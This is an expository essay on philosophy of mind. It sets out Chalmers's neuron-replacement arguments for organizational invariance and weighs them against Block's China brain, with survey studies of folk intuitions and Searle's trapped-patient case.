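# Fading and dancing qualia: neuron-replacement arguments for functional organization, weighed against the China brain

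## What functional organization is, and the question in dispute

Philosophers of mind disagree about what makes a brain conscious. Some think the material matters, either living neurons or something in their chemistry. Others think only the arrangement matters, so that anything whose parts affected one another as neurons do would have the same experiences, whatever it was made of. Two families of thought experiment favor opposite answers.

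In the neuron-replacement case, surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron did. They then replace the other neurons one by one until only chips remain. Each replacement leaves the signals to the rest of the brain unchanged, so the person talks and acts as before. It is hard to believe that the person's experiences of colour and pain could disappear while they went on sincerely describing them. The case suggests that the silicon brain feels whatever the original brain felt.

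In the China brain, a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block made famous, the population of China does the work of a mind. Each person does the job of one small component, the people pass signals by radio, and the network as a whole controls a body. It is hard to believe that this crowd has a headache of its own, in addition to any headaches of the people in it, so the natural verdict is that the right arrangement is not enough for pain. But if the silicon patient still feels pain because the arrangement has survived, then a crowd with the same arrangement should feel pain too.

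The dispute concerns qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. It also depends on what "the same arrangement" means. The philosopher David Chalmers gives the most careful definitions in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), which defends the view that arrangement is what counts.

### Components, states and dependency rules

Chalmers defines a system's functional organization as the abstract pattern of causal interaction among its parts, and between those parts and the system's inputs and outputs. A specification of this organization lists the components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the input and the previous states of all the components. The rules also determine the output. The specification includes nothing else, so it leaves open what the components are made of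 and what their states physically are.

For example, a very small system might have three parts, A, B and C, and a single input, each either on (1) or off (0). At each time step, A takes the input's previous state, B takes A's previous state, and C turns on if A and B differed at the previous step and off otherwise. C's state is the output. The table below omits C's previous state because it affects nothing.

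| Input now | A now | B now | A next | B next | C next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The system detects changes in its input. If everything is off and the input switches on, then after one step A is on and B is off. After two steps both are on, and C has come on because A and B differed one step earlier. After three steps C is off again. Whenever the input switches on or off, the output comes on two steps later and stays on for one step.

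An engineer could build this from three relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. A closed relay counts as on, a clock pulse marks each step, and a lamp shows the state of relay C. Three people in a field could do the same job with flags, where a raised flag counts as on. Person A watches a light on a far hill, B watches A's flag, and C watches both A's and B's flags. A bell marks each step, and when it rings, each person sets their flag according to what they saw just before. None of them needs to know that together they detect changes in the light.

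The relays and the people both realize the organization in the table. To realize an organization in Chalmers's sense, a physical system must be divisible into the right number of parts with the right number of states, and the causal dependencies among those parts must match the specified ones. Three people who raised and lowered their flags in the same sequence by reading from a script would not realize the table, because A's flag would have gone up even if the light had stayed dark.

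One physical system has many functional organizations, depending on the grain of the description, which is how finely it divides the system into parts and states. The three relays can also be described as a system of two parts by treating A and B as a single part with four states, and this coarser description still predicts every output. Chalmers notes that one could probably describe the brain as just two interacting components, the hemispheres, though such a description would be of little use. For his purposes, the grain must be fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, meaning what it does and what it would do in other circumstances. He thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough and that a coarser level might be, and he works mostly with neurons.

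Two systems that match neuron for neuron also match at any coarser level, but many systems could match at a coarser level and differ in detail. The claim that a coarse match guarantees the same experience is therefore much stronger than the claim that a neuron-for-neuron match does, and an objection to the first does not necessarily apply to the second.

Two systems can share a table of rules and still have different experiences at a given moment. Chalmers gives the example of a sleeping twin, whose brain might have the same organization as his own while he is awake. He therefore also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states at that moment. Systems that meet both conditions are functional isomorphs. The relay circuit with A closed and the flag-bearers with all flags down share their organization but are not isomorphs at that moment. They become isomorphs if flag-bearer A raises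 a flag.

### The principle of organizational invariance

Chalmers uses these terms to state the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has qualitatively identical experiences. On this principle, a silicon functional isomorph of a person looking at a ripe tomato would have the same experience of red as the person.

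The principle could fail in two ways. An isomorph of a conscious person might have no experience at all, which philosophers call absent qualia. The China brain, as its critics describe it, is an example. The isomorph might instead have different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original sees red, which is called inverted qualia. A defender of the principle has to rule out both, and an argument against absent qualia does not automatically count against inverted qualia.

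The principle is also conditional, in that if a system is conscious, so are its isomorphs. It does not specify which organizations give rise to experience. It implies that the flag-bearers jointly feel something if the relays do, but leaves open whether the relays do. It also does not cover a machine that only talks like a person, since the machine could produce the same conversation by different internal steps. Chalmers treats the principle as a constraint that a fundamental theory of consciousness ought to satisfy, not as such a theory itself.

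One can take the slogan "same organization, same experience" in three senses, and the arguments in this field bear on them very differently.

The strongest reading is an identity claim, that having a headache simply is having parts organized in a certain way and in a certain state, much as water simply is H₂O. The most ambitious forms of functionalism are claims of this kind. One of them, analytic functionalism, is the view that the identity follows from what words like "headache" mean.

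A different claim is that organization guarantees experience in every conceivable world, whether or not the two are the same thing. In the same way, having three straight sides guarantees having three angles, although sides are not angles. A coherent description of a crowd that is organized like a brain but feels nothing would be a counterexample to this claim. Using that description against the identity claim requires the further assumption that whatever can be coherently described is really possible. One reason to doubt this assumption is that people could once coherently describe water that was not H₂O.

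The third claim is that organization guarantees experience under the actual laws of nature. A situation is nomologically possible if those laws permit it, which is a much narrower condition than being conceivable. We can easily conceive of a stone that floats upward when released, but the laws of nature rule it out. On this view, an isomorph of a conscious person that has no experience is likewise conceivable but nomologically impossible.

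Chalmers defends only this last claim. He accepts that absent and inverted qualia are at least intelligible, but replies that this has no bearing on the laws of our world, any more than an intelligible world without relativity could refute Einstein. An objector who uses the China brain against him therefore has to judge that a real crowd organized this way would lack experience, not just that it could in some coherent story.

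Chalmers gives two reasons not to use the replacement cases to establish one of the stronger claims. First, it seems intelligible, however unlikely, that a person's experience could fade without their noticing, and something similar holds for experience that flickers unnoticed. So one cannot simply derive a contradiction from these cases. Second, the replacement argument starts from the known fact that a creature with a certain organization, *F*, is conscious. If unnoticed fading were contradictory, it would follow necessarily that *if* one system with *F* has a certain experience, every system with *F* has it, but not that systems with *F* must be conscious. The conditional would still hold in a world where brains produced no experience at all. Showing that systems with *F* must be conscious would require an independent argument that brains necessarily produce experience. Analytic functionalism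 might supply one, but it would already contain the conclusion.

Chalmers calls the resulting position nonreductive functionalism. On this view, organization fixes experience as a matter of natural law, but experience need not reduce to organization. The view is compatible with property dualism, on which experiences are additional features of the world that laws connect to physical ones, and with some versions of physicalism, on which experiences are nothing over and above the physical. Speaks's course handout *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* (2018) likewise notes that the argument assumes nothing about whether the odd cases are impossible outright. Chalmers accepts that, on his position, silicon duplicates of a human being, duplicates built of water pipes, and a suitably organized population would all be conscious.

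He does not claim to prove the principle, and notes that nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. He uses a series of neuron replacements to try to show that the consequences of denying the principle are harder to accept than one might have expected.

### Who used neuron replacement before 1995, and for what

The idea was then about fifteen years old and came from a dispute about meaning. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), John Searle argued that no program could by itself give a machine a mind, and that only machines with internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains could think. In his best-known example, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce sensible replies in Chinese. Some critics proposed a program that copied every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia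 of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle replied by imagining the man operating water pipes and valves laid out like the speaker's neurons. He thought it obvious that nothing there would understand Chinese.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary on Searle's article in the same journal, asked what would happen if chips gradually replaced a speaker's brain cells, each chip keeping the input and output of the cell it replaced. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, the speaker would keep talking as usual but "would eventually stop meaning anything by it." Pylyshyn found this astonishing and offered it as a reason to reject the view. His argument was about intentionality, the capacity of thoughts and words to be about things, and not about felt experience. Steven Savitt returned to the theme in the same journal in 1982, in a short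 piece on Searle and the brain-simulator reply.

In *Against Neural Chauvinism* (1985), Cuda used gradual replacement to argue against the view, which he attributed to Searle, that a conscious organism must be made of the proper material, with neurons as the obvious candidate. Searle has objected to such readings, and in a reply in The New York Review of Books he denied thinking that a computer would lack consciousness because it is made of transistors. He holds that certain neurobiological processes cause consciousness, and that any other system that causes it must have causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's. This leaves open whether silicon could have those powers, but it still conflicts with organizational invariance, because Searle does not accept that copying the pattern of neural activity is enough to copy them.

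The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same procedure. According to Özkural's *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2018), which calls it the brain prosthesis experiment, Moravec held that conscious experience would not change as electronic neurons replaced biological ones. Özkural contrasts this with Searle's view in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), which was supposedly that experience would gradually vanish. The passage that Chalmers quotes from that book is more tentative. Searle describes a patient who goes blind as the chips go in and hears their own voice, out of their control, reporting a red object. He presents this as one possibility, and another is that the patient slowly becomes paralysed. Chalmers sets the paralysis case aside because the principle applies only where the chips preserve the brain's organization, and chips that leave someone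 paralysed have not done so.

Chalmers acknowledges that neuron-replacement thought experiments were already familiar. He used them because he thought the argument over populations and water pipes had ended in a stand-off, with each side appealing to its own intuitions and little to decide between them.

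## The China brain: the intuition that organization is not enough

The population in that stand-off comes from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Block was arguing against functionalism as an identity claim, on which pain is a functional state. He describes a robot with a crowd inside its head, then a whole country connected to a body by radio, and treats the two as variants of one case.

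### From a machine table to a country

Both cases rely on a machine table, which is a list of rules. Each rule specifies the system's output and next state, given its current state and input. Block's example is a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and accepts five- and ten-cent coins.

| State now | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nickel | nothing | 2 |
| 1 | dime | Coke | 1 |
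| 2 | nickel | Coke | 1 |
| 2 | dime | Coke and a nickel | 1 |

State 2 is the state of having already taken a nickel. As with the relays and the flag-bearers, many different devices could realize the table. Machine functionalism holds that a much longer table describes a person, and that each of the person's mental states is one of the states in that table. On this theory, anything that realizes the person's table and is in the state identified with pain is in pain.

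The robot looks human from the outside. Inside its hollow head, the nerves from the sense organs light up a bank of lamps, and a set of buttons drives the nerves that control movement. A card on a bulletin board shows the current state. Little men, or homunculi, live in the head, and each is responsible for one line of a table that describes you. For example, one man's job is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card reads G and lamp 17 comes on. A robot version of the Coke machine would need four such men, one for each line.

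Block then gives the job to the billion people who lived in China at the time. Each person gets a two-way radio that connects them to other people and to the artificial body, and satellites visible throughout the country display the state card. The government has agreed to run the system for an hour. Block sees nothing absurd in a radio link between a person and their brain. He imagines a future in which people send their brains out for cleaning and stay connected to them by radio while going about their business.

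Block answers several doubts about whether the crowd could have your organization. One is that the crowd runs for only an hour, which seems too short, since your organization also determines how you would react to a week of doing nothing but reading *Reader's Digest*. But a machine table consists of conditionals about what the system would do given each input in each state, and these can all be true of a system that exists for only an hour. Another is that a flood on the Yangtze could disrupt the crowd but not you. Block replies that only neural signals in the artificial body count as inputs to this system, so the flood is a breakdown rather than an input, like a bomb inside a computer.

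The crowd would also be very slow, perhaps too slow to hold a conversation. Block doubts that speed matters, since we might meet intelligent beings who seemed almost motionless until we watched them on time-lapse film, and who could understand us only by slowing down films of us. If speed did matter, he could appeal instead to a homunculi-headed system that works at normal speed. Such a system need only be possible in the broadest sense, even if our laws of nature rule it out. That possibility is enough to counter the claim that mental states are identical to functional states, but not Chalmers's weaker claim that organization determines experience under our laws of nature.

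### How much Block claims

Block claims only that there is "prima facie doubt" whether these systems have any mental states at all, and especially whether they have qualia. If there is nothing it is like to be the system, it can be in the table state that functionalists identify with a certain sensation without having that sensation, so the two would not be identical. He calls this the Absent Qualia Argument.

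Block concedes that such intuitions are often wrong and says he will not rest his case on one. He adds a burden-of-proof principle that we should reject a doctrine if it has an absurd consequence that we have no independent reason to believe, if nothing explains the absurdity away, and if we have no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place. He thinks functionalism, in the form he mainly attacks, meets all these conditions. He also admits that explaining the absurdity away would undermine his argument.

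Block considers what he would say if X-rays showed that his own head was full of trained fleas, each carrying out one line of his table. He cannot decide whether he would still know that he had experiences. If he would not, he would have to doubt his own qualia along with those of every other homunculi-headed creature. If he would, then at least one flea-head has qualia, which is what he doubts. He compares the question to asking someone who doubts that God exists what they would say if they turned out to be God.

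The doubt affects some versions of functionalism more than others. Commonsense functionalism defines mental states by the causal relations that everyone knows about. In Block's toy example, pain is the state that skin damage causes and that makes people say "ouch" and worry, and worry makes them wrinkle their brow. A simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recording could fit that definition and feel no pain. Block thinks the homunculi-headed robot raises the same problem for every longer definition of this kind.

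Psychofunctionalism instead defines mental states by the causal relations that scientific psychology discovers, including relations to unconscious processes such as searching a stored list. Here Block accepts an independent reason to credit the crowd with a mind. If it matched you in every respect that psychology studies, any psychological theory true of you would be true of it, and he thinks it would share your beliefs and memories. He still doubts that it would have qualia, because he suspects that psychology does not explain them. For instance, an experiment on the relation between loudness and sound intensity would give the same results whether a subject's qualia were normal, inverted or absent. He tentatively suggests that qualia depend on the physiology or chemistry of our information processing rather than on the flow of information itself, which would be a biological theory of consciousness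 in the sense used here.

### A table is coarser than a brain

Each of Block's citizens carries out a rule about the whole person, rather than standing for a part of the brain. The rules come from a machine table, which treats the person as being in one state at a time. Only one rule applies at each step, so one citizen acts while the rest of the billion wait.

The flag-bearers in the earlier example worked differently, because each stood for a component and all three set their flags at every bell. Their organization could also be written as a machine table. Three flags have eight possible combinations, and the light can be on or off, so the table would have sixteen lines. The robot's method would then need sixteen people to do the work of the three flag-bearers.

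This matters to the dispute with Chalmers because his replacement cases preserve organization neuron by neuron. Someone could judge that Block's original crowd feels nothing and still think that a neuron-for-neuron copy of a brain would feel whatever the brain felt. But Chalmers does not give this reply, and a complete machine table meets his minimum condition for how fine-grained the organization must be, because it determines everything the system would do.

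In a footnote, Block considers a device in which a billion little men each simulate one of your neurons, and writes that intuition "seems to founder" in this case. The device would share your psychological mechanisms but match your neurology only at a very abstract level. He takes this to suggest that our verdicts depend partly on how far a system's psychology and physiology differ from ours. Block is therefore least confident about the case that conflicts most directly with the neuron-replacement arguments.

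Other philosophers use that finer grain from the start. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a textbook chapter, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson give each Chinese citizen the job of one neuron. When a citizen gets calls from certain phone numbers, they dial certain others. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson report that many people still have a strong intuition that the system lacks mental states like ours, although they think a functionalist can reasonably reject this intuition.

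### Too few people, or too many to picture

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a billion people would be far too few. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), they argued that adequately representing the mind's complexity would take at least 10^30,000,000 homunculi. We can't comprehend a crowd that large, so any intuition about it would be worth little.

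The number gets that large because every possible pattern of input has its own person. One human eye has roughly a hundred million light-sensitive cells. If each cell is either on or off, the eye has 2^100,000,000 possible patterns, which is about 10^30,000,000. Sayan replies that the Churchlands were wrong to assume that every combination of input and state needs its own homunculus, and argues that a mind could be simulated without so many. In the flag example, assigning people to parts instead of table lines cut the number needed from sixteen to three. Assigning people to neurons reduces the number far more. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each of a billion citizens would have to do the work of about 86 of them.

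The Churchlands' point therefore counts mainly against Block's own version of the China brain. People who imagine a billion citizens, each following one line of a table, are probably imagining a system that could not do what a person does. They may be right that it feels nothing, but their intuition may not tell us much about a system that could do what a person does.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson instead think the intuition arises because the system is so much bigger than we are that we cannot see it as one cohesive thing. An intelligent creature the size of a microbe, travelling through a human brain, would see widely spaced objects sending simple signals back and forth and might conclude that no intelligence was present. It would be wrong, and they think people who deny that the China brain has a mind are making the same mistake.

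This can be only part of the explanation, because the robot's homunculi fit inside an ordinary head and the robot still seems to many people to feel nothing. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson also offer the reply for states like belief and intelligence, and leave feeling to a later chapter. The microbe's mistake is easier to understand with intelligence than with feeling. If it could see the whole brain and follow how the signals produced speech, it would have good reason to think the brain intelligent, but it might still wonder why any of this activity felt like something.

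The intuition might instead come from the crowd's members already having minds of their own. Hilary Putnam, an early functionalist, proposed in 1967 that nothing that feels pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organization pain requires. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain. Block rejects the rule, partly because of an imagined case in which tiny people in spaceships imitate the elementary particles of your body. He also cites studies of patients whose surgeons had cut the main nerve bundle between the two halves of the brain. These studies suggest that each half has the organization of a sentient being, so Putnam's rule might imply that ordinary people feel no pain.

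### Is a brain any less surprising?

Chalmers answers the intuition that a population could not have experience by arguing that it is no less surprising for a mass of neurons to have it. Nobody who saw a brain for the first time, without knowing what it did, would guess that it felt anything. If strangeness is a reason to deny that the crowd has experience, it should also be a reason to deny that the brain does.

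Block had already raised the same worry himself. He admits that no physical mechanism seems a plausible seat of qualia, "least of all a brain," and asks whether grey matter is any better suited than a group of little men. He answers that we know we have both brains and qualia, so we know that systems with brains can have qualia, even though no theory explains how. He thinks this gives us an overwhelming reason to set aside doubts about brains, and that we have no comparable reason for homunculi-heads. His argument is partly empirical, since it depends on our knowing what is inside our own heads, but he does not consider this a defect.

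Block is right that brains and crowds are not on a par, since we know that brains can be conscious and have no such knowledge about crowds. But knowing this does not make our intuition about what could be conscious any more reliable. If that intuition goes wrong about brains, the one kind of system where we can check it, then it is weak evidence about crowds. Block can still point out that we have no independent evidence that crowds are conscious. That is a reason to withhold belief that a crowd feels anything, but a much weaker reason to believe that it feels nothing.

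He also argues that the homunculi-heads differ from us because people designed them to mimic us. The best explanation of the robot's winces is therefore its design, not pain. This undercuts any inference from the robot's behaviour to its feelings, but it provides no evidence that the robot has none. The same point would apply to the silicon chips in the replacement cases, so a defender of organizational invariance needs some reason other than behaviour to think that such systems are conscious.

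### What people say about groups

Philosophers often present the verdict on the China brain as common sense, and psychologists and philosophers have tried to test this. The best-known evidence is a 2008 paper by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, which Reuter reviews along with later work in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*. Knobe and Prinz found that writers often use phrases such as "Microsoft intends" or "Microsoft decides", but not phrases that attribute pain or happiness to the company. They also asked people to rate sentences about an invented firm, Acme Corporation, from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural").

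The sentence saying that Acme intends to release a new product averaged 6.3, while the one saying that it experiences great joy averaged 3.7. "Acme Corporation regrets its recent decision" got 6.1, but "Acme Corporation feels regret" got 2.8. Knobe and Prinz took this to mean that ordinary people credit groups with intentions but not with feelings, which is roughly the division Block draws for his psychofunctional crowd.

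The ratings are only indirect evidence about the China brain. A company does not have the organization of a brain, so a functionalist would also expect it to feel nothing. Sytsma and Machery made the related objection that Knobe and Prinz had not controlled for the differences in function and behaviour between corporations and people. People may give low ratings because they see how little a company has in common with someone who feels regret, not because they think groups are the wrong kind of thing to have feelings.

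The wording of the sentences also affects the results. According to Reuter, Adam Arico (2010) gave people sentences about McDonald's and about a man named Donald, varying whether they included the word "feeling" and whether they said what the subject was upset about. Including "feeling" made no difference to how natural the sentences sounded, but adding "about the court's ruling" made a substantial difference. Knobe and Prinz had not balanced their sentences for this. People still found it stranger to call McDonald's upset than to call Donald upset, but mainly when the sentence gave no reason. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, concludes that better balanced studies have not reproduced the original contrast between intentions and feelings.

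It is also unclear whether people who say that a company is upset are talking about the company or its members. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) asked people to replace the group's name with a pronoun and found that they tended to choose a plural one for mental states, as if they had the members in mind. They did this for intentions as much as for feelings. Mark Phelan argues in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* that ordinary people think of mental states in terms of what those states do. He and Wesley Buckwalter found that people were as willing to attribute happiness and anger to a ghost as to its living counterpart, provided that the ghost's states had the right causes and effects. Even if he is right about how people use the words, that would not show that a crowd with the right organization has feelings.

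People may not be thinking of qualia when they answer such questions. In a study that Reuter describes, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2010) told people about a robot that could tell colours apart and one that avoided harmful stimuli. On a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), people without philosophical training gave an average of 5.15 for whether the first robot saw red, but 2.54 for whether the second felt pain. Those with a background in philosophy gave 3.48 for seeing red. Most philosophers would count seeing red and feeling pain as the same general kind of experience, so the answers may reflect some distinction other than whether a state has qualia.

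People also deny feeling to entities that are not groups. Knobe reports in *Scientific American* that people attributed exactly the same pattern of mental states to God as to Google. People don't usually think of God as a group, so Google's having many members can hardly explain the pattern.

The study closest to Block's example is Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian's *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?* (2010). They compared how people in Hong Kong and the United States responded to sentences like Knobe and Prinz's. People in both places found it less natural to attribute feelings to groups than to individuals, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the intuition that there is nothing it is like to be a collectivity is "to some extent, culturally specific."

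Huebner and his co-authors had reason to expect a cultural difference. They cite work by Yoshihisa Kashima and colleagues, who found that people in East Asia are far more willing than Westerners to treat groups as agents, and so as single entities (passages reproduced in Soyo_Kim's 2025 reading notes). Huebner and his co-authors use this comparison against philosophers who reject functionalism because collective experience seems absurd. Their results support a limited version of that criticism. Both populations hesitated to attribute feelings to groups, so the hesitation is not merely Western, but its strength varied with culture. None of the surveys asked about a crowd organized like a brain.

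## The fading qualia argument, step by step

Chalmers starts with someone who is conscious, himself, and asks what he would experience partway through a gradual change into something that supposedly feels nothing. His argument does not depend on judging whether a strange system feels anything. *The Conscious Mind* (1996) added detail to the 1995 version and answered several objections.

The argument is a reductio, which means that he assumes the view he wants to reject and derives something very hard to believe from it. It has seven steps:

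1. Suppose that absent qualia are nomologically possible. Then there could be a functional isomorph of Chalmers, called Robot, that has no experience because it has silicon chips where he has neurons.
2. If Robot could exist, so could a replacement series running from Chalmers to Robot, in which each system differs only slightly from the last and all of them are functional isomorphs of Chalmers.
3. Chalmers has rich experience and Robot has none, so experience must either end at one small step of the series or fade over several.
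4. Experience would not end at one small step.
5. If experience faded, some system in the series would be conscious, rational and unimpaired, and yet wrong about nearly everything it was experiencing.
6. Conscious beings that are rational and unimpaired do not go wrong about their experience on that scale.
7. So Robot would have experience after all, and absent qualia are not nomologically possible.

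Speaks compresses this into two premises: (1) if absent qualia are empirically possible, so are fading qualia, and (2) fading qualia are not empirically possible. The first holds only if experience cannot end suddenly, so it relies on step 4. Silicon is just an example. If someone thinks experience depends on some other feature of neurons, Robot can be a system that lacks that feature.

### Building the series

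The series of cases starts with Chalmers himself, and in the next case a chip replaces one of his neurons. A neuron receives chemical and electrical signals from its neighbours and sends out signals of its own. Tiny transducers on the chip convert the incoming signals into digital form. The chip then computes how the neuron would have responded, and tiny effectors release the same chemicals and produce the same electrical output as the neuron would have.

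Chalmers's argument does not depend on how the chip produces the right output. The chip could simulate the processes inside the neuron or look up the output for each input in a stored list. Either way, the neighbouring neurons receive the signals the original neuron would have sent.

In the second case, the surgeons also replace a neighbouring neuron. If both chips kept all their transducers and effectors, the first would have to turn its digital result into chemicals, and the second would have to turn the chemicals back into a digital signal. The surgeons therefore remove those between the two chips and connect the chips directly, with the same kind of link that joins the corresponding chips in Robot. The state of the first chip must still affect the second as the first neuron affected its neighbour.

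The block of chips grows in this way until it fills the brain. At each stage, chemical signals remain only among the surviving neurons and at the border where they meet the chips. The direct links between chips matter because, if every chip kept its own transducers, the finished brain would still use chemical signals, and a critic could say that these preserved experience. With direct links, no biochemical process plays an essential role in the last system, which is a copy of Robot.

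Chalmers mostly ignores the brain's other cells, such as glia, but if they contribute to the brain's processing, they count as components and the surgeons replace them too. The system stays connected to a body throughout, so it can see, hear and speak. He sets aside the question of whether engineers could build such chips.

### Could experience end at a single step?

Suppose Chalmers is at a basketball game, hearing fans shout, smelling junk food, seeing bright red and yellow uniforms and feeling a throbbing headache. If his experience ends suddenly as his neurons are replaced, surgeons could replace some number of them, perhaps 40 billion, without dulling any of these sensations. If they replaced one more, he would experience nothing, though he would keep cheering.

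Chalmers's main objection is that this would require a discontinuity found nowhere else in nature. He writes that in all known fundamental laws, a quantity that depends on a continuous quantity varies without jumps. Small causes often have large effects, but this doesn't require a jump. For example, a tiny difference in how a pencil stands on its point can decide whether it falls to the left or to the right. The pencil's position a second later still depends continuously, though very steeply, on its starting tilt, and some starting tilts would leave it at angles in between. If experience worked like this, it would drop very quickly over a short stretch of the series but still pass through intermediate stages, so it would still fade.

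A whole neuron might seem too large a unit for this comparison, since it contains a vast number of molecules. In *Mind Uploading*, a paper about moving minds from brains to computers, Chalmers (2014) replies that if replacing one neuron ended all experience, surgeons could instead replace that neuron in ten or more parts, one after another. Experience would then either fade over those parts or end with one of them, which surgeons could divide in the same way. Repeating this eventually leads either to fading or to a person's entire experience depending on a few molecules.

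A sudden end to experience would also have to come at some particular point in the replacement, and any point seems arbitrary. Nothing about having half of one's neurons left, or a quarter, suggests that experience should stop there. Very steep fading has the same problem to some extent, because it would be just as hard to explain why the drop came where it did.

In the 1995 paper, though not in the book, Chalmers adds that we could switch back and forth between the critical neuron and its chip, making a whole field of experience blink on and off. The apparent absurdity of this is a weaker objection than the other two. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames with gaps between them. We would not expect to notice such gaps, since we would not be conscious during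 them, so unnoticed blinking may be less strange than it seems. Mogensen avoids the dilemma by proposing that partway along the series it becomes indeterminate whether the person is conscious, so that experience neither fades nor ends suddenly.

### Joe at the basketball game

If experience does not end suddenly, it must fade, and Chalmers asks what it would be like to be Joe, a system about halfway along the series. Joe is at the same game, and because he is a functional isomorph of Chalmers, he says everything Chalmers would say. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his headache. But his experience has faded, so he sees something like tepid pink and murky brown, hears only a distant rumble and feels only the mildest twinge.

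Joe's colours might be faint or almost black instead of pink, or he might have lost his visual experience but kept his auditory experience. Chalmers argues that any gradual loss has to include someone like Joe, because bright experiences must become less bright before they disappear, and a person who can see many shades of red must at some point see fewer. If every experience stayed bright and every distinction remained until they all vanished at once, experience would have ended suddenly.

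Joe is therefore wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Chalmers grants that a change in the meaning of Joe's words might remove some of these errors, but argues that it does not help with distinctions between shades. Perhaps, after enough replacements, Joe uses "red experience" to refer to the pink experiences he now has when he looks at red things, and so his report is true. But suppose that one player wears scarlet and another wears a slightly darker crimson. Joe's visual system still responds differently to the two, and he says that they look different to him, although he experiences both as the same pink. His claim that they look different is false even if he has changed what he means by "red".

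Joe also cannot find out that he is wrong. He can look again, compare the two shirts or think carefully about whether the colours have become duller, but each check is a process in his brain that runs just as it would have in Chalmers. Chalmers would correctly conclude that his experience was vivid, and Joe reaches the same conclusion about his own. If a belief is a state that plays the right role in thought and action, Joe sincerely believes this.

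Robot makes the same claims, but Chalmers finds Robot less puzzling. If Robot has no experience at all, there is in a sense nobody to be wrong. Joe, however, is conscious, can reason as well as anyone, and has experiences he could be right about.

The argument depends on Chalmers's premise that a conscious being can generally judge its experience correctly if it has the concepts it needs to think about that experience and its reasoning is unimpaired. He treats this as an empirical fact, and one of the most obvious we have about consciousness. He accepts that some people can be badly wrong. People with blindness denial believe that they can see when they probably have no visual experience, but Chalmers says that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe's works as well as Chalmers's own. Whether people know their own experience as well as this premise requires is a separate dispute.

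Experience does fade in some familiar cases, but these are not counterexamples, because functioning changes along with experience. As people fall asleep, their experience fades, but they also react more slowly and do not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's experience of colour is less rich than ours, and it is also worse at telling colours apart. Experience presumably also becomes poorer as we go back through our evolutionary ancestors to creatures as simple as trilobites, but functioning changes there too. To be like Joe, someone falling asleep would have to go on describing the room in full detail and insisting that it looked as vivid as ever, and nobody does this.

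These examples support Chalmers only up to a point. They show that experience and functioning change together in creatures with ordinary brains, but none involves a partly silicon brain. Someone who thinks that neurons are what make us conscious could accept all the examples and say that the connection breaks when silicon replaces the neurons. Chalmers would reply that we have no evidence of such a break, and that without such evidence we should expect the connection to hold.

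### Searle's trapped patient

Searle describes a version of the replacement in which the patient is not mistaken about their fading experience. If fading would be like this, step 5 is false, because a person's experience could disappear without the person being wrong about it.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle imagines that your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind. Doctors put silicon chips into your visual cortex, and your sight returns. As the deterioration continues, they add more chips until your whole brain is silicon. In one version, your behaviour stays normal while your consciousness shrinks. You notice this and want to cry out that you are going blind, but when the doctors hold up a red object, your voice says that you see it. Eventually you have no experience at all, though your doctors think you are fine.

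Joe is content and mistaken about his experience. Searle's patient has true beliefs about their experience and is horrified, but those beliefs have no effect on what the patient says.

Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could support these beliefs. The patient now believes "I can't see anything", wants to cry out and feels amazed, none of which was true of Chalmers at the game. Unless beliefs are independent of the physical world, as a very strong kind of dualist might hold, a new belief requires a difference in some process in the system, even if it never affects behaviour. But the replacement preserved every process at the level of neurons. The surviving neurons are doing exactly what they did when they helped to support the thought that it was a nice game. The chips are unlikely to support the new beliefs either, since Searle would hardly say that they do. The only other possibility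 is some strange interaction between neurons and silicon that makes no difference to any of the processing.

Chalmers admits that a change of material might turn a few experiences from red to blue. He finds it far less plausible that this change could turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" If it could, a person's beliefs would depend on their physical state in an arbitrary way, and the same pattern of activity would be pleasure in neurons and despair in silicon.

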